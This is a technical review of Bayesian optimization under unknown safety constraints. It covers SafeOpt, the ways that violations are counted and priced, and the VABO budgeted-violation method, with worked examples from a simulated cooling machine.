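# Tolerating Bounded Constraint Violations in Bayesian Optimization

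## Bayesian optimization and the rule that no query may be unsafe

Bayesian optimization is a method for finding a good setting of a system when each trial takes a lot of time or money and nobody has a formula for how the result depends on the setting. A computer fits a probabilistic model to the results so far, uses the model to choose the next trial, and repeats until the time or money runs out. The idea goes back at least to Kushner in 1964. It reached robot hardware in 2007, when Lizotte and colleagues used it to tune the gait of a walking robot. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 papers that used it on physical machines.

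Many such machines have limits that a bad trial can break. Some versions of the method forbid any trial that might break a limit. Others learn the limits as they go and favour settings that look safe, but they allow any number of unsafe trials as long as the final setting is safe. Methods in between allow some unsafe trials but cap them.

Suppose the operator of a cooling machine can adjust a few set-points and wants to use as little electricity as possible while keeping the gas leaving the compressor below a certain temperature. Xu, Jones and colleagues (2021) tuned a simulated machine of this kind in *VABO* (violation-aware Bayesian optimization). Let x be the set-points, f(x) the energy use, and g(x) the gas temperature minus its limit, so that x is safe when g(x) ≤ 0. Each query runs the machine at x until it settles and gives a noisy reading of both f and g.

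### Model, acquisition, query

The usual model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. Its main ingredient is the kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the function's values at x and x′. For the common kernels this covariance falls as the two settings move apart, which encodes the assumption that similar settings behave similarly. After t queries with measured values y_t, and with a prior mean of zero, the prediction at any untried x is normal with mean and variance

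μ_t(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + s²I)⁻¹ y_t

σ_t²(x) = k(x, x) − k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + s²I)⁻¹ k_t(x)

Here k_t(x) lists the covariances between x and the t settings already tried, K_t is the t × t matrix of covariances among those settings, I is the identity matrix, and s² is the variance of the measurement noise. The mean is a weighted sum of past measurements. The variance starts at k(x, x) and shrinks near settings already tried. Energy and temperature each have their own Gaussian process, with predictions μ_f, σ_f and μ_g, σ_g.

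For example, suppose that before any run the model gives g a mean of 0 degrees and a standard deviation of 10 degrees at every setting. One run, measured with an accurate thermometer, then comes out 8 degrees under the limit. At a nearby setting whose temperature has a correlation of 0.9 with the temperature at the first, the formulas give g a mean of −7.2 degrees and a standard deviation of 4.4 degrees.

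Two methods are commonly used to judge safety from this prediction. The confidence bound μ_g ± βσ_g gives a range for the true value, with β setting its width. At β = 2 the range runs from −15.9 to +1.5 degrees, so overheating remains possible. The feasibility probability is Φ(−μ_g/σ_g), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, and it is 0.95 here. The two methods give equivalent tests, because the upper bound μ_g + βσ_g is at most zero exactly when the feasibility probability is at least Φ(β). For β = 2 that threshold is about 0.977, so a setting with a 95% chance of being safe fails.

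An acquisition function then scores every candidate, and the highest score decides the next query. A good score has to balance settings that look cheap against settings about which the model is still uncertain. One simple rule picks the setting with the smallest optimistic estimate of energy use, μ_f − βσ_f. Another, expected improvement, asks how far below the best energy use so far, f⁺, the next run will land on average, counting anything worse than f⁺ as zero:

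EI(x) = (f⁺ − μ_f(x)) Φ(z) + σ_f(x) φ(z), with z = (f⁺ − μ_f(x)) / σ_f(x)

where φ is the standard normal density. Evaluating this costs almost nothing next to an hour of running the machine, so a computer can afford to search over it thoroughly. The machine then runs at the winning setting, the new readings go into the model, and the next round begins.

### Safe at the end, unrestricted on the way

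Nothing so far involves the temperature limit. The most direct way to bring it in came from Gardner, Kusner and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian Optimization with Inequality Constraints*. They let f⁺ be the best value among safe queries only, and they count an unsafe setting as no improvement at all. If the models of f and g are independent, the expected improvement under these rules is a simple product:

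EI_c(x) = EI(x) · Φ(−μ_g(x)/σ_g(x))

If there are several constraints and they are also independent, the score is multiplied by one such probability for each. Gelbart, Snoek and Adams (2014), in *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*, arrived at the same weighting. Their example is a food company that wants a cookie with fewer calories that at least 95% of tasters still like. They require that the final recipe satisfy the constraint with high probability. A bad batch during the search wastes only a tasting session.

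This scheme only multiplies the expected improvement by the feasibility probability, so a setting that may be unsafe can still score highest if its expected improvement is large enough. For example, at a setting of the cooling machine further from the first run, with a correlation of 0.5, the model predicts a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 8.7, which gives a feasibility probability of about 0.68. This lowers the score by about a third. If the expected energy saving is large enough, the machine still runs at that setting, with roughly a one in three chance of overheating.

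Gardner and colleagues' constrained method made many unsafe queries in their own tests. In a two-dimensional simulation with 30 evaluations, 14 of its queries broke the constraint, against 22 for uniform random sampling. They then tuned an approximate search algorithm for speed, on condition that its accuracy did not drop. On average, between 54% and 97% of the method's queries broke this constraint, depending on the dataset, and random sampling broke it less often on six of the eight datasets. Gardner and colleagues sensibly explain that the fastest settings lie right where accuracy starts to fail, so a method that looks for speed concentrates its queries there. The unsafe queries also helped the model locate that boundary. In a second simulation, the safe region was so small that none of 30 random samples hit it, but the constrained method used its unsafe samples to work out where the region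 was.

All of this is fine when a violation only wastes some computing time. But Gelbart and colleagues also mention chemical syntheses in which certain combinations of reagents explode. For these, they would have the user list the forbidden combinations beforehand, which only works if the user knows them.

### SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the standard algorithm for limits that are unknown and dangerous to violate. It was intended for medical treatment, robot control and recommender systems. SafeOpt requires that, with high probability, every query in the entire run is safe. The original version maximizes f and treats a setting as safe when f stays above a threshold, so one function measures both performance and safety. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig,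 2016) used separate functions for the two to tune a quadrotor. That version is described below, with the signs reversed to fit the cooling machine.

1. Start from a safe seed: one or more settings known to be safe beforehand, such as the factory set-points.
2. Compute the bounds μ ± βσ on f and g at every candidate on a finite grid. Intersect each new interval with the earlier ones, so that the bounds can tighten but never loosen.
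3. Update the safe set, admitting only settings whose upper bound on g is at most zero.
4. Within the safe set, mark two kinds of candidate. Possible optima are settings whose lower bound on f is no higher than the smallest upper bound on f in the safe set. Expanders are settings where a sufficiently cool reading would allow the algorithm to admit at least one new setting.
5. Query whichever marked candidate has the widest interval, update the models, and return to step 2.

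When the search stops, the answer is the safe setting with the lowest upper bound on f.

Step 3 comes in two forms. The original uses a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how much g can change per unit of distance between settings. If the upper bound at a safe setting x is u(x), then a setting x′ at distance d is safe whenever u(x) + L·d ≤ 0. Sui and colleagues note that in practice the Gaussian process bound at x′ is enough to judge whether x′ is safe, without L. *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) uses this simpler form.

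The expanders in step 4 distinguish SafeOpt from a merely cautious search. Sui and colleagues compared it with a variant that stays inside the same kind of safe set but always queries the most promising setting there. On random test functions the variant did worse on average, because it sometimes ignored poor settings at the edge of the safe set that it had to test before it could reach the settings beyond them. Berkenkamp and colleagues report that SafeOpt's early queries tend to go almost entirely to expansion, since the most uncertain safe settings usually lie on the boundary, and that the search for the optimum takes a larger share later.

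Sui and colleagues also tested SafeOpt on recorded data from rats with spinal cord injuries. The task was to choose where to place stimulating electrodes, and a poor placement is often painful. An ordinary optimizer with no safety rule crossed the threshold fairly quickly, while SafeOpt explored a large part of the safely reachable placements.

### What the guarantee assumes and what it promises

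The proof needs the true g to lie inside its bounds at every setting and in every round, with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a failure probability that the user picks. A normal distribution's usual two standard deviations do not deliver this, because they cover one setting at one moment. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give the most common valid choice as

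β_t = B + R √(2(γ_{t−1} + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

Each symbol stands for something the user has to know or calculate. The noise must have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. The information gain, γ_{t−1}, is the most that one could learn about the unknown function from t − 1 noisy measurements, as measured by mutual information. The user can calculate it from the kernel.

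The awkward one is B, an upper bound on the norm of g in the kernel's function space (its reproducing kernel Hilbert space). The basic members of that space are weighted sums of kernel functions, g(x) = Σ α_i k(x, x_i), with squared norm Σ α_i α_j k(x_i, x_j). Roughly, the norm is large when g takes large values or wiggles more than is typical for the kernel.

An engineer may have some idea of L, the number of degrees the temperature can change per unit of set-point, but hardly anyone has an idea of B. Fiedler and colleagues consider this a central obstacle to practical use and propose an algorithm whose safety depends on L and a bound on the noise, not on B. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) keeps the norm but over-estimates it, and proves safety for the resulting algorithm. Stenger and colleagues report that practitioners usually fix β at a constant such as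 2 or 3 instead, which often invalidates the proof.

Sui and colleagues proved that, if all the assumptions hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ every query is safe and, after a finite number of queries, the reported setting is within ε of the best one reachable from the seed. The number of queries needed grows with the number of reachable settings and with 1/ε².

The reachable set is built up from the seed. If g is known to within ε at every setting in the seed, some neighbouring settings can be proved safe by the Lipschitz argument. Learning g to within ε at those settings allows more to be proved safe, and the set is complete when repeating this process adds nothing new. No algorithm that learns g only to within ε can certify a setting outside this set, so Sui and colleagues use the best setting inside it as their benchmark instead of the global optimum. If a band of overheating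 settings lies between the factory set-points and a much better region, SafeOpt can work correctly and still never reach that region.

The seed's location therefore matters a great deal. Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026), in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, encountered this problem when tuning mobile-phone antennas, where one evaluation may take up to a day. A small or badly placed seed requires extra evaluations or leaves the search stuck in a local optimum, so they start the model with data from similar antennas.

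### Regret and information gain

Regret measures how much performance a search gives up, so it can be used to compare these methods. For a single query, it is the gap between the query's result and that of the best safe setting. Simple regret is this gap for the best safe query found so far, and it suits a machine on a test bench, where only the final setting matters. Cumulative regret is the sum of the gaps over all queries, and it suits a machine already in service, where every trial takes place during real operation.

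Theory usually bounds cumulative regret. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009) gave the first sublinear regret bounds for Gaussian process models, meaning that the bounds grow more slowly than the number of queries T and the average loss per query tends to zero. The bounds depend on the information gain γ_T because a search that can learn most of a function from a few measurements need not keep making high-loss queries for long. According to *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020), the standard confidence-bound method has regret of order √(γ_T T) when f is a random draw from the Gaussian process, and of order γ_T √T when f is a fixed function with bounded norm, ignoring logarithmic factors. The second bound is only informative if γ_T grows more slowly than √T. γ_T is smaller for smoother kernels.

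Regret can be negative when an optimizer makes unsafe queries, because an unsafe setting can perform better than the best safe one. An overheating machine, for example, may well use less electricity than it would at the best safe setting. Similarly, in the synthetic tests of Sui and colleagues, who measured regret against the best reachable setting, the optimizer with no safety rule had regret below zero. A low regret figure is therefore of little use in judging a method that permits violations unless the violations are also measured.

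### The ground between

Many real problems fall between SafeOpt and constrained expected improvement in how strictly they must avoid constraint violations. Fiedler and colleagues, who work on methods that allow no unsafe queries, describe a spectrum of settings. They give the example of a robot whose crashes do no damage and only waste a run. They do not consider SafeOpt the right tool there, since a few crashes are acceptable and bolder exploration may lead to a better controller.

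The cooling machine is a similar case. Xu and colleagues let the temperature exceed its limit slightly and briefly if this speeds up the search, but large violations can damage expensive hardware. They give the optimizer a budget for the total cost of violations. The problem resembles safe Bayesian optimization when the budget is zero and becomes ordinary constrained Bayesian optimization when it is infinite. Stenger and colleagues also treat a limited budget of failures as a case between the two.

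## Ways to measure and price constraint violations

Anyone who wants to limit violations first has to decide how to add them up. Suppose the cooling machine makes five queries, and the gas temperature minus its limit is −2, +1, −3, +4 and −1 degrees. The machine has overheated twice, by 1 degree and by 4 degrees. Depending on the measure, this run can count as flawless, bad or something in between.

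### Counts, rates and the largest violation

The simplest measure is the number of violations, which is 2 here. *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (Marco, von Rohr et al., 2020) fixes a budget B before the run and allows at most B failures in T evaluations. One of its examples is tuning an industrial drill to drill faster, where a few of the settings tried might break a drill bit. Counting makes sense there, because the operator has to replace a broken bit however unsuitable the setting was. It makes less sense for the cooling machine, because an excess of 1 degree counts the same as an excess of 40 degrees, so a limit on the count does nothing to keep the allowed violations small.

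The violation rate is the number of violations divided by the number of queries, or 40% here. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) lets the user choose in advance a target rate α that the share of unsafe queries over the whole run must not exceed. In its example, a company tests candidate drugs on patients and wants few of the drugs to have side effects. The rate does not depend on how serious the side effects are or when they occur. With α = 10% and 100 queries, the first ten could all be unsafe.

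If the number of queries T is known beforehand, a target violation rate of α is the same as a budget of αT violations. Otherwise, extra safe queries can lower the rate without reducing the number of violations. In the example, fifteen more runs at the safe factory set-points lower the rate from 40% to 10%, although the compressor has overheated just as many times.

The largest violation in the example is 4 degrees. This measure suits limits where one large excess does the damage, but it is the same whether the machine ran 4 degrees too hot once or every time. *Violation-Aware Contextual Bayesian Optimization for Controller Performance Optimization with Unmodeled Constraints* (Xu, Jones and colleagues, 2024) lets the user cap the cost of any single query, which amounts to a preset cap on the largest violation.

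### Running totals

Net cumulative violation is the positive part of the sum of g over all queries. In the example the sum is −1, so the net cumulative violation is 0, the same as for a run with no violations. Zhou and Ji (2022) use this measure in *On Kernelized Multi-Armed Bandits with Constraints*. Guo, Zhu and Liu (2023) argue in *Rectified Pessimistic-Optimistic Learning for Stochastic Continuum-armed Bandit with Constraints* that it is unsuitable for safety. In their counterexample, g alternates between −1 and +1 for 1,000 queries. The running total never rises above zero, yet half the queries are unsafe. *Constrained Efficient Global Optimization of Expensive Black-box Functions* (2022) also treats it as a weak measure, because it can miss severe violations.

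Letting slack offset violations is right for some constraints. Zhou and Ji mention energy use in wireless communication, where low use in one hour makes up for high use in another. They also mention a cloud computing service in which 95% of jobs must finish within some time limit. Whether offsetting works there depends on how g is defined. Suppose g is the share of late jobs under a configuration, minus 5%. If every configuration handles equally many jobs, a net total of zero then means that no more than about 5% of all jobs were late. But if g is the delay minus the time limit, half the jobs could be late even when the net total is zero. Offsetting is wrong for a compressor's temperature limit, because a cool run does not repair damage from overheating on the previous run.

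Positive cumulative violation adds up only the excesses, so it is 1 + 4 = 5 in the example. Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, call it cancellation-free. It can never be smaller than the net version. What it leaves out is how the total splits into individual violations, as a comparison with two other runs makes clear:

| Measure | −2, +1, −3, +4, −1 | +1, +1, +1, +1, +1 | −1, −1, +5, −1, −1 |
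|---|---|---|---|
| Number of violations | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Violation rate | 40% | 100% | 20% |
| Largest violation | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Net cumulative violation | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Positive cumulative violation | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Quadratic cost | 17 | 5 | 25 |

All three runs have the same positive cumulative violation. By count, the run with five slight excesses is the worst and the run with one large excess is the best. Quadratic cost (the sum of the squared excesses) reverses this ranking.

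The terms "soft" and "hard" have different meanings in different papers. Guo and colleagues call the net total "soft" violation and the positive total "hard" violation. In *Replicable Constrained Bandits*, Bollini, Genalti and colleagues (2026) instead call a constraint soft if the positive total should stay small, and hard if every round must satisfy it. Readers therefore have to check the formula behind any claim that a method handles "soft constraints".

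### Choosing a cost for each violation

The most flexible measure is a user-defined cost, which Xu and colleagues introduced in VABO. The 2024 version also uses it. The user chooses a budget B and a function c that turns the size of a violation into a cost. The sum of c([g]+) over the run must stay within B, where [g]+ is the positive part of g.

Xu and colleagues impose only three conditions on the cost function c: a violation of size zero has zero cost, a larger violation never costs less than a smaller one, and c is left-continuous. Left-continuity allows the cost to jump, but the lower cost applies at the jump itself. This guarantees that there is a largest violation whose cost stays within a given budget B, and they write its size as c⁻¹(B).

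The shape of c expresses a judgment about harm:

- **A step function** costs 1 for any violation and 0 otherwise, so the total is just the number of violations. It fits the drill bit.
- **A linear cost**, c(s) = s, gives the positive cumulative violation. It fits wear that is proportional to the excess, so that one violation of 4 degrees does as much harm as four of 1 degree.
- **A quadratic cost**, c(s) = s², fits harm that grows faster than the excess. Twice the excess costs four times as much.
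- **An infinite cost** beyond some size expresses a hard limit. If the compressor fails for certain at 3 degrees over, the five-query run has infinite cost, whatever the other four queries did.

Xu and colleagues' conditions require a finite cost. This hardly matters in practice, because any cost larger than the whole budget has the same effect as an infinite one, as does their cap on a single query. No choice of c can reproduce net cumulative violation, because c is never negative and so a safe query can't offset earlier violations.

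Xu and colleagues chose the quadratic cost for their simulated cooling machine. Excessive temperatures break down the oil in the refrigerant and increase wear, and they often come with high pressures that can fatigue the metal of the pipes. Small, brief excesses are unlikely to affect the machine's long-term health, but a large one can damage the insulation of the motor windings even if it is brief. Xu and colleagues tried budgets of 0, 10 and 20, measured in squared degrees. A budget of 10 allows ten violations of 1 degree or one of about 3.2 degrees. The five-query run uses 1² + 4² = 17, so it would exceed a budget of 10 but fit within 20.

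Squaring the violation is still a rough choice, because nobody measured how much each degree of violation shortens the compressor's life. Xu and colleagues say the cost function and the temperature limit could also be tuned by experiment.

### Preset limits and proved bounds

The methods above that use the count, the rate, the largest violation or the summed cost require the user to set a number before the run starts. For the two running totals, researchers have mostly proved how fast the total can grow. Guo and colleagues show that, with high probability, the positive cumulative violation of their method after T queries is of order γ_T √T, where γ_T is the information gain. For the squared exponential kernel, a common choice, this grows more slowly than T, so the average violation per query tends to zero, though the total may keep growing as long as the search continues.

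A bound like this can be useless for a short run. Suppose that f and g both have a norm of at most 1 and that the kernel is the squared exponential, scaled so that k(x, x) = 1. Then g can never exceed 1, so the total violation over 100 queries can't exceed 100. The terms in Guo and colleagues' bound add up to more than 160 in this case, even if the measurements are perfect. Such results are good evidence that a method eventually learns to avoid violations, but an engineer with a hundred trials can't use them to set a violation budget.

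A preset limit, on the other hand, is useful only if the method can keep to it. A limit on the number of failures is easy to keep as long as failures are visible, because the operator can stop the search after the Bth one. A cost budget is harder to keep, since one query with an unexpectedly large violation can exceed the whole budget. Xu and colleagues therefore guarantee only that the total and the largest cost stay within their limits with a probability that the user chooses. They calculate that probability from the Gaussian process model of g, so it is wrong if the model is wrong. Zhang and colleagues give a much stronger guarantee by proving that their rate limit holds for any g, although a rate limit is a weaker kind of limit.

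### Several constraints

A cooling machine may have limits on both temperature and pressure, and violations measured in degrees and bars can't be added directly. Xu and colleagues give each constraint its own cost function and its own budget B_i, and their guarantee covers all the budgets at once, so the user doesn't have to decide how many bars are as bad as one degree. A single shared budget would require that conversion, but it would also let a search that stays within the pressure limit use more of the budget on temperature violations.

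Bollini and colleagues instead total the positive violations of each constraint separately and report the largest total. If that number is 5, one constraint may have been violated, or all of them. Summing before taking the maximum can also give a different result from taking the maximum first. Suppose one query breaks only the temperature limit, by 4 units, and the next breaks only the pressure limit, by 4 units. The largest total is 4, but taking the worst violation at each query and then summing gives 8.

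### How long a violation lasts

So far each query has contributed one number, but the temperature changes during a trial. For the cooling machine, g uses only the settled temperature, so a brief spike before the temperature settles does not count. Xu and colleagues change the set-points every 180 seconds, so each violation lasts about equally long and the sum over queries roughly accounts for duration.

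When trials are longer, g itself can include how long a violation lasts. Pandit and colleagues do this for a simulated building in which an algorithm picks one of eight thermostat schedules each day after seeing the weather forecast. They measure discomfort in kelvin-hours outside the band from 21 to 25.5 °C, with a limit of 10 per day. The schedules that save the most energy would reach about 35.

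A violation of ten kelvin-hours can mean being one degree too warm for ten hours or five degrees too warm for two. If the short hot spell is worse, one can square the excess before adding it up over time, which gives 10 for the long mild spell and 50 for the short hot one.

In the main version of the method, the limit of 10 still applies to the average over all kinds of day, so a policy may exceed it in a heat wave if it stays well below it in mild weather. Pandit and colleagues point this out and give a second version that applies the limit to each day's conditions separately.

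### Noisy readings

All these definitions use the true value of g, but the optimizer's measurements of g may be noisy. Zhang and colleagues treat the noiseless and noisy cases separately. Without noise, the optimizer can count unsafe queries exactly and guarantee that their rate stays below α. With noise, it can guarantee this only with probability at least 1 − δ, and the user has to know a bound on how often large measurement errors occur.

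Measurement errors matter most close to the limit, where a good search tends to make many of its queries. If the thermometer's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 degree, the five-query run has a 31% chance of at least one reading on the wrong side of the limit. With the same thermometer, if the true temperature is exactly 1 degree below the limit in each of 100 queries, about 16 readings will be above it. Counting those readings as failures would exhaust a budget of ten, although the machine never overheated.

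Costs computed from raw readings also come out too high on average. If the true excess is 4 degrees and the thermometer is equally likely to show 3 or 5, the quadratic cost comes out as 9 or 25, which averages 17 instead of 16. With the normal errors above, the expected cost of the five-query run is about 19, while the true cost is 17. Pandit and colleagues similarly note that taking the positive part of each noisy cost before averaging leads to a different and more pessimistic constraint. An optimizer that charges its budget this way will be more cautious than the user intended. Xu and colleagues assume that the user can measure or estimate g, and they charge the resulting value to the budget as if it were exact.

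### Budgets of zero and infinity

If the limit is zero, most of the measures agree. Limiting the number of violations, their rate, the largest violation or the positive cumulative violation to zero means that no query may be unsafe. Marco and colleagues therefore call SafeOpt and its relatives zero-budget strategies. Net cumulative violation is an exception, as the five-query run shows. A cost budget can be another, because the conditions on c allow it to be zero for excesses of up to, say, half a degree. A budget of zero then permits these excesses, which is the same as raising the temperature limit by half a degree.

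At the other extreme, an infinite cost budget, a target rate of 100%, or a count budget as large as the number of queries never restricts the search, so the problem becomes ordinary constrained Bayesian optimization.

With a budget of zero (B = 0), the method of Xu and colleagues follows the strict rule but does not become SafeOpt. It chooses the query with the highest constrained expected improvement among the settings that are safe with high probability, whereas SafeOpt also uses queries to enlarge its safe set. In the VABO tests, the zero-budget version therefore behaved differently from safe Bayesian optimization.

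## A budget for the size of violations

When the violation budget is positive but finite, an optimizer has to set how much of it to risk on each query. VABO requires every candidate setting to pass a test that gets stricter as violations use up the budget.

### How VABO chooses a query

Besides the cost function c and the budget B, the user picks a number of queries T and, as with SafeOpt, supplies at least one safe setting. In the method of Xu and colleagues, the computer then goes through these steps at query t:

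1. Subtract the cost of all earlier violations from the budget, which leaves B_t = B − Σ c([g(x_τ)]+), with the sum over all queries τ before t.
2. Allow the next query to spend at most β_t B_t, where β_t is a fraction between 0 and 1 that the user sets.
3. Find the largest excess that this amount can pay for, m_t = c⁻¹(β_t B_t).
4. Admit every setting x for which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − ε_t that g(x) ≤ m_t. Here ε_t is the small risk of overspending that the user accepts at this query.
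5. Among the admitted settings, query the one with the highest constrained expected improvement.
6. Charge any violation to the budget and update the models. Stop after T queries, or earlier if the remaining budget drops below zero, and return the best safe setting found.

The model's prediction of g(x) is normal, so the test in step 4 is

Φ((m_t − μ_g(x)) / σ_g(x)) ≥ 1 − ε_t

or, equivalently, μ_g(x) + z_t σ_g(x) ≤ m_t, with z_t = Φ⁻¹(1 − ε_t). This is the confidence-bound test of strict safe optimization with the limit raised by m_t degrees. If there are several constraints, VABO multiplies their probabilities and requires the product to be at least 1 − ε_t.

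Xu and colleagues suggest checking every point on a grid to find the best admitted setting when there are fewer than six set-points. For larger problems, they suggest a gradient-based search from several starting points.

### An example with a budget of 10

Suppose the violation cost is the square of the excess, the budget is 10 squared degrees, and β_t = 1, so that any query may use all of the remaining budget. At first the permitted excess is √10, or about 3.16 degrees. If one query overheats the machine by 2 degrees, it uses 4 squared degrees and leaves 6, so the next excess may be at most √6, or about 2.45 degrees. The permitted excess shrinks slowly because of the square root, and VABO still permits an excess of 1 degree when nine tenths of the budget is gone.

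Now take a candidate with a predicted mean excess of 1 degree and a standard deviation of 1 degree. It meets the 2.45-degree limit with a probability of about 0.93, but a 7% risk on each of 20 queries would add up quickly. If the user wants the whole run to stay within budget with a probability of at least 90% and splits the risk evenly over 20 queries, the risk allowed per query is ε_t = 1 − 0.9^(1/20), or about 0.005. VABO therefore rejects the candidate. It would admit a candidate with the same mean only if the standard deviation were below about 0.57 degrees.

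Even then, VABO would probably not query it. The score in step 5 still uses the original limit, and a setting with a mean excess of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.57 has only a 4% chance of being safe, which reduces its expected improvement by 96%. So VABO rarely queries settings that its model predicts are unsafe, and it uses most of its budget on settings that look safe but turn out to violate the limit.

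The two untried cooling machine settings from the earlier example are more typical candidates. The nearer one had a predicted mean of −7.2 degrees and a standard deviation of 4.4, so with the same ε_t, its upper bound is about 4.0 degrees over the limit. At the start of a run, VABO can try this setting with a budget of 20, which allows a violation of up to 4.5 degrees, but not with a budget of 0 or 10. The further one, with a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 8.7, would need a budget of about 330. Ordinary constrained expected improvement could pick either setting.

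### Why the total stays within the budget

The proof is short. Let E_t be the event that the search completes t queries at a total cost of no more than B. If E_{t−1} has happened, the remaining budget B_t is not negative. VABO then picks a query whose cost is at most β_t B_t, and so at most B_t, with a probability of at least 1 − ε_t. This gives P(E_t) ≥ (1 − ε_t) P(E_{t−1}), and repeating the argument from the first query to the last gives

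P(E_T) ≥ (1 − ε_1)(1 − ε_2) ⋯ (1 − ε_T) = 1 − δ

where δ is the risk of overspending in the whole run.

The proof uses only the admission test, so the user can replace constrained expected improvement with another score and keep the guarantee. The guarantee also holds for any β_t of at most 1, which only affects how quickly the search can use the budget. For instance, β_t = 1/(T − t + 1) divides the remaining budget evenly among the remaining queries. With a budget of 10 for 20 queries, the first query could use 0.5, which allows an excess of 0.7 degrees.

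This choice matters a great deal when the cost function only counts violations. If β_t = 1 and the budget still covers one violation, m_t is infinite and VABO admits every setting. A search with a budget of three violations could use all three in its first few queries.

The guarantee covers only the violation budget, and it does not limit how far violations can exceed that budget. Xu and colleagues prove no bound on regret, so the evidence that VABO optimizes well is experimental.

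The guarantee also assumes that g is a random draw from the Gaussian process model. Under that assumption, VABO can use normal quantiles, such as the z_t of about 2.56 in the example. VABO's bounds only have to hold at the one setting it queries in each round, whereas SafeOpt's have to hold at every setting at once. But the resulting 90% is an average over functions drawn from the model, so it isn't guaranteed for any particular machine. A machine that behaves unlike a typical draw can exceed its violation budget far more often. This is a practical worry, since Stenger and colleagues mention a racing-car study in which badly chosen Gaussian process settings led to safety violations.

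### The vapour-compression study

The cooling machine that Xu and colleagues simulated is a vapour-compression machine, the type used in air conditioners. The simulator consists of 12,114 differential equations. Its behaviour has been checked against a real machine, though its numbers do not represent any product. The optimizer set the position of the expansion valve, which controls refrigerant flow, and the speeds of the indoor and outdoor fans. A separate control loop adjusted the compressor to hold the room temperature. The limit on the gas temperature was 331 K, or about 58 °C.

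The 2021 preprint shows a single run for each method. After 20 queries with a budget of 10, VABO had found a setting that used about 9% less power than the best initial safe setting. It improved slightly faster than ordinary constrained optimization and much faster than a version of SafeOpt. Ordinary constrained optimization accumulated a violation cost of more than ten times that budget, mostly in its last few queries. From query 12 onwards, it made large changes to the valve while keeping the indoor fan slow. The gas temperature is very sensitive to the valve, so the fan speeds have to change with it. The ordinary method's score does not penalize a combination of settings for how badly it might overheat.

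One run per method is weak evidence, because the result can depend on where the search starts. In the 2022 conference version, Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment 11 times from different safe starting points, with these averages and standard deviations:

| Method | Power at best safe setting (W) | Total violation cost |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt version | 473.1 ± 3.7 | 1.3 ± 2.4 |
| VABO, budget 0 | 466.9 ± 13.3 | 0.02 ± 0.05 |
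| VABO, budget 10 | 462.3 ± 12.3 | 9.2 ± 6.4 |
| VABO, budget 20 | 459.5 ± 2.4 | 17.2 ± 5.4 |
| Constrained optimization, no budget | 463.9 ± 6.9 | 140.4 ± 104.1 |

The clearest result, in the last column, is that VABO with a budget of 10 reached about the same power as ordinary constrained optimization with one fifteenth of the violation cost. The ordinary method's extra violations did not measurably improve power here.

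The reduction in power relative to the SafeOpt version is real but small, at 2.3% for a budget of 10 and 2.9% for a budget of 20. It is harder to establish that the budget itself reduces power. Raising the budget from 0 to 10 lowered the average power by 4.6 W, which is less than one standard error of the difference if the runs are treated as independent. Raising it from 0 to 20 lowered the average by 7.4 W, or about 1.8 standard errors. Results were much more consistent with the budget of 20, with a standard deviation of 2.4 W instead of 13.3 W. A few of the more restricted runs may have got stuck at poor settings, but the averages alone aren't enough to confirm this.

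Some runs also exceeded their budget. The runs with a budget of 10 used 9.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 6.4. If none had used more than 10, the standard deviation would have been below 3, so at least one run must have used 13 or more. This is consistent with the guarantee. Xu and colleagues set ε_t to 0.01 because it worked well in their study, which allows each run a chance of about 18% (1 − 0.99^20) of exceeding its budget, so about two such runs in 11 would be unsurprising. They also set β_t to 1 after finding that its value made little difference. An engineer who wants a 90% or 99% chance of staying within budget would have to choose a smaller ε_t, which would probably slow the search.

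### Why a budget of zero beat SafeOpt

Even with a budget of zero, when neither method is supposed to make unsafe queries, VABO found better settings on average than the SafeOpt version. Xu and colleagues suggest that SafeOpt wastes many queries on enlarging its safe set, whereas VABO's safe set grows only as a side effect of queries chosen to reduce power.

The violation costs partly support this explanation. VABO's average cost was 0.02, compared with 1.3 for the SafeOpt version, so VABO did not do better by taking more risks. The short run probably helped VABO too, since 20 queries gave SafeOpt little time to benefit from its early expansion.

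However, the difference of 6.2 W is only about 1.5 standard errors, so the 11 runs are inconclusive. In tests by Sui and colleagues, SafeOpt did better than its variant without expansion. Skipping expansion probably helps only when good settings lie close to the seed or when every step towards them lowers power.

### Changing weather

Set-points that are safe on a mild morning may overheat the compressor on a hot afternoon. VABO does not account for weather, so Xu and colleagues extended it in 2024 to violation-aware contextual Bayesian optimization, or VACBO. Before each query, the optimizer measures the outdoor temperature and humidity, which it cannot control. These measurements become extra inputs to the Gaussian processes, so a run in one kind of weather also gives information about similar weather.

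The score also has to change, because expected improvement compares a candidate with the best result so far, which may come from a cool hour and be impossible to match in the heat. VACBO instead compares the candidate with the lowest power that the model's mean predicts for the current weather. This minimum is taken over all set-points, including those predicted to cause overheating, so it may be lower than any safe setting can achieve.

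VACBO also spends its budget more gradually. Xu and colleagues set the amount that query t may spend to

B_t = min{ max{ B·S_t − cost so far, 0 }, B^max }

The sequence S_t never decreases and ends at S_T = 1, so the budget becomes available gradually. B^max is the most that any single query may use.

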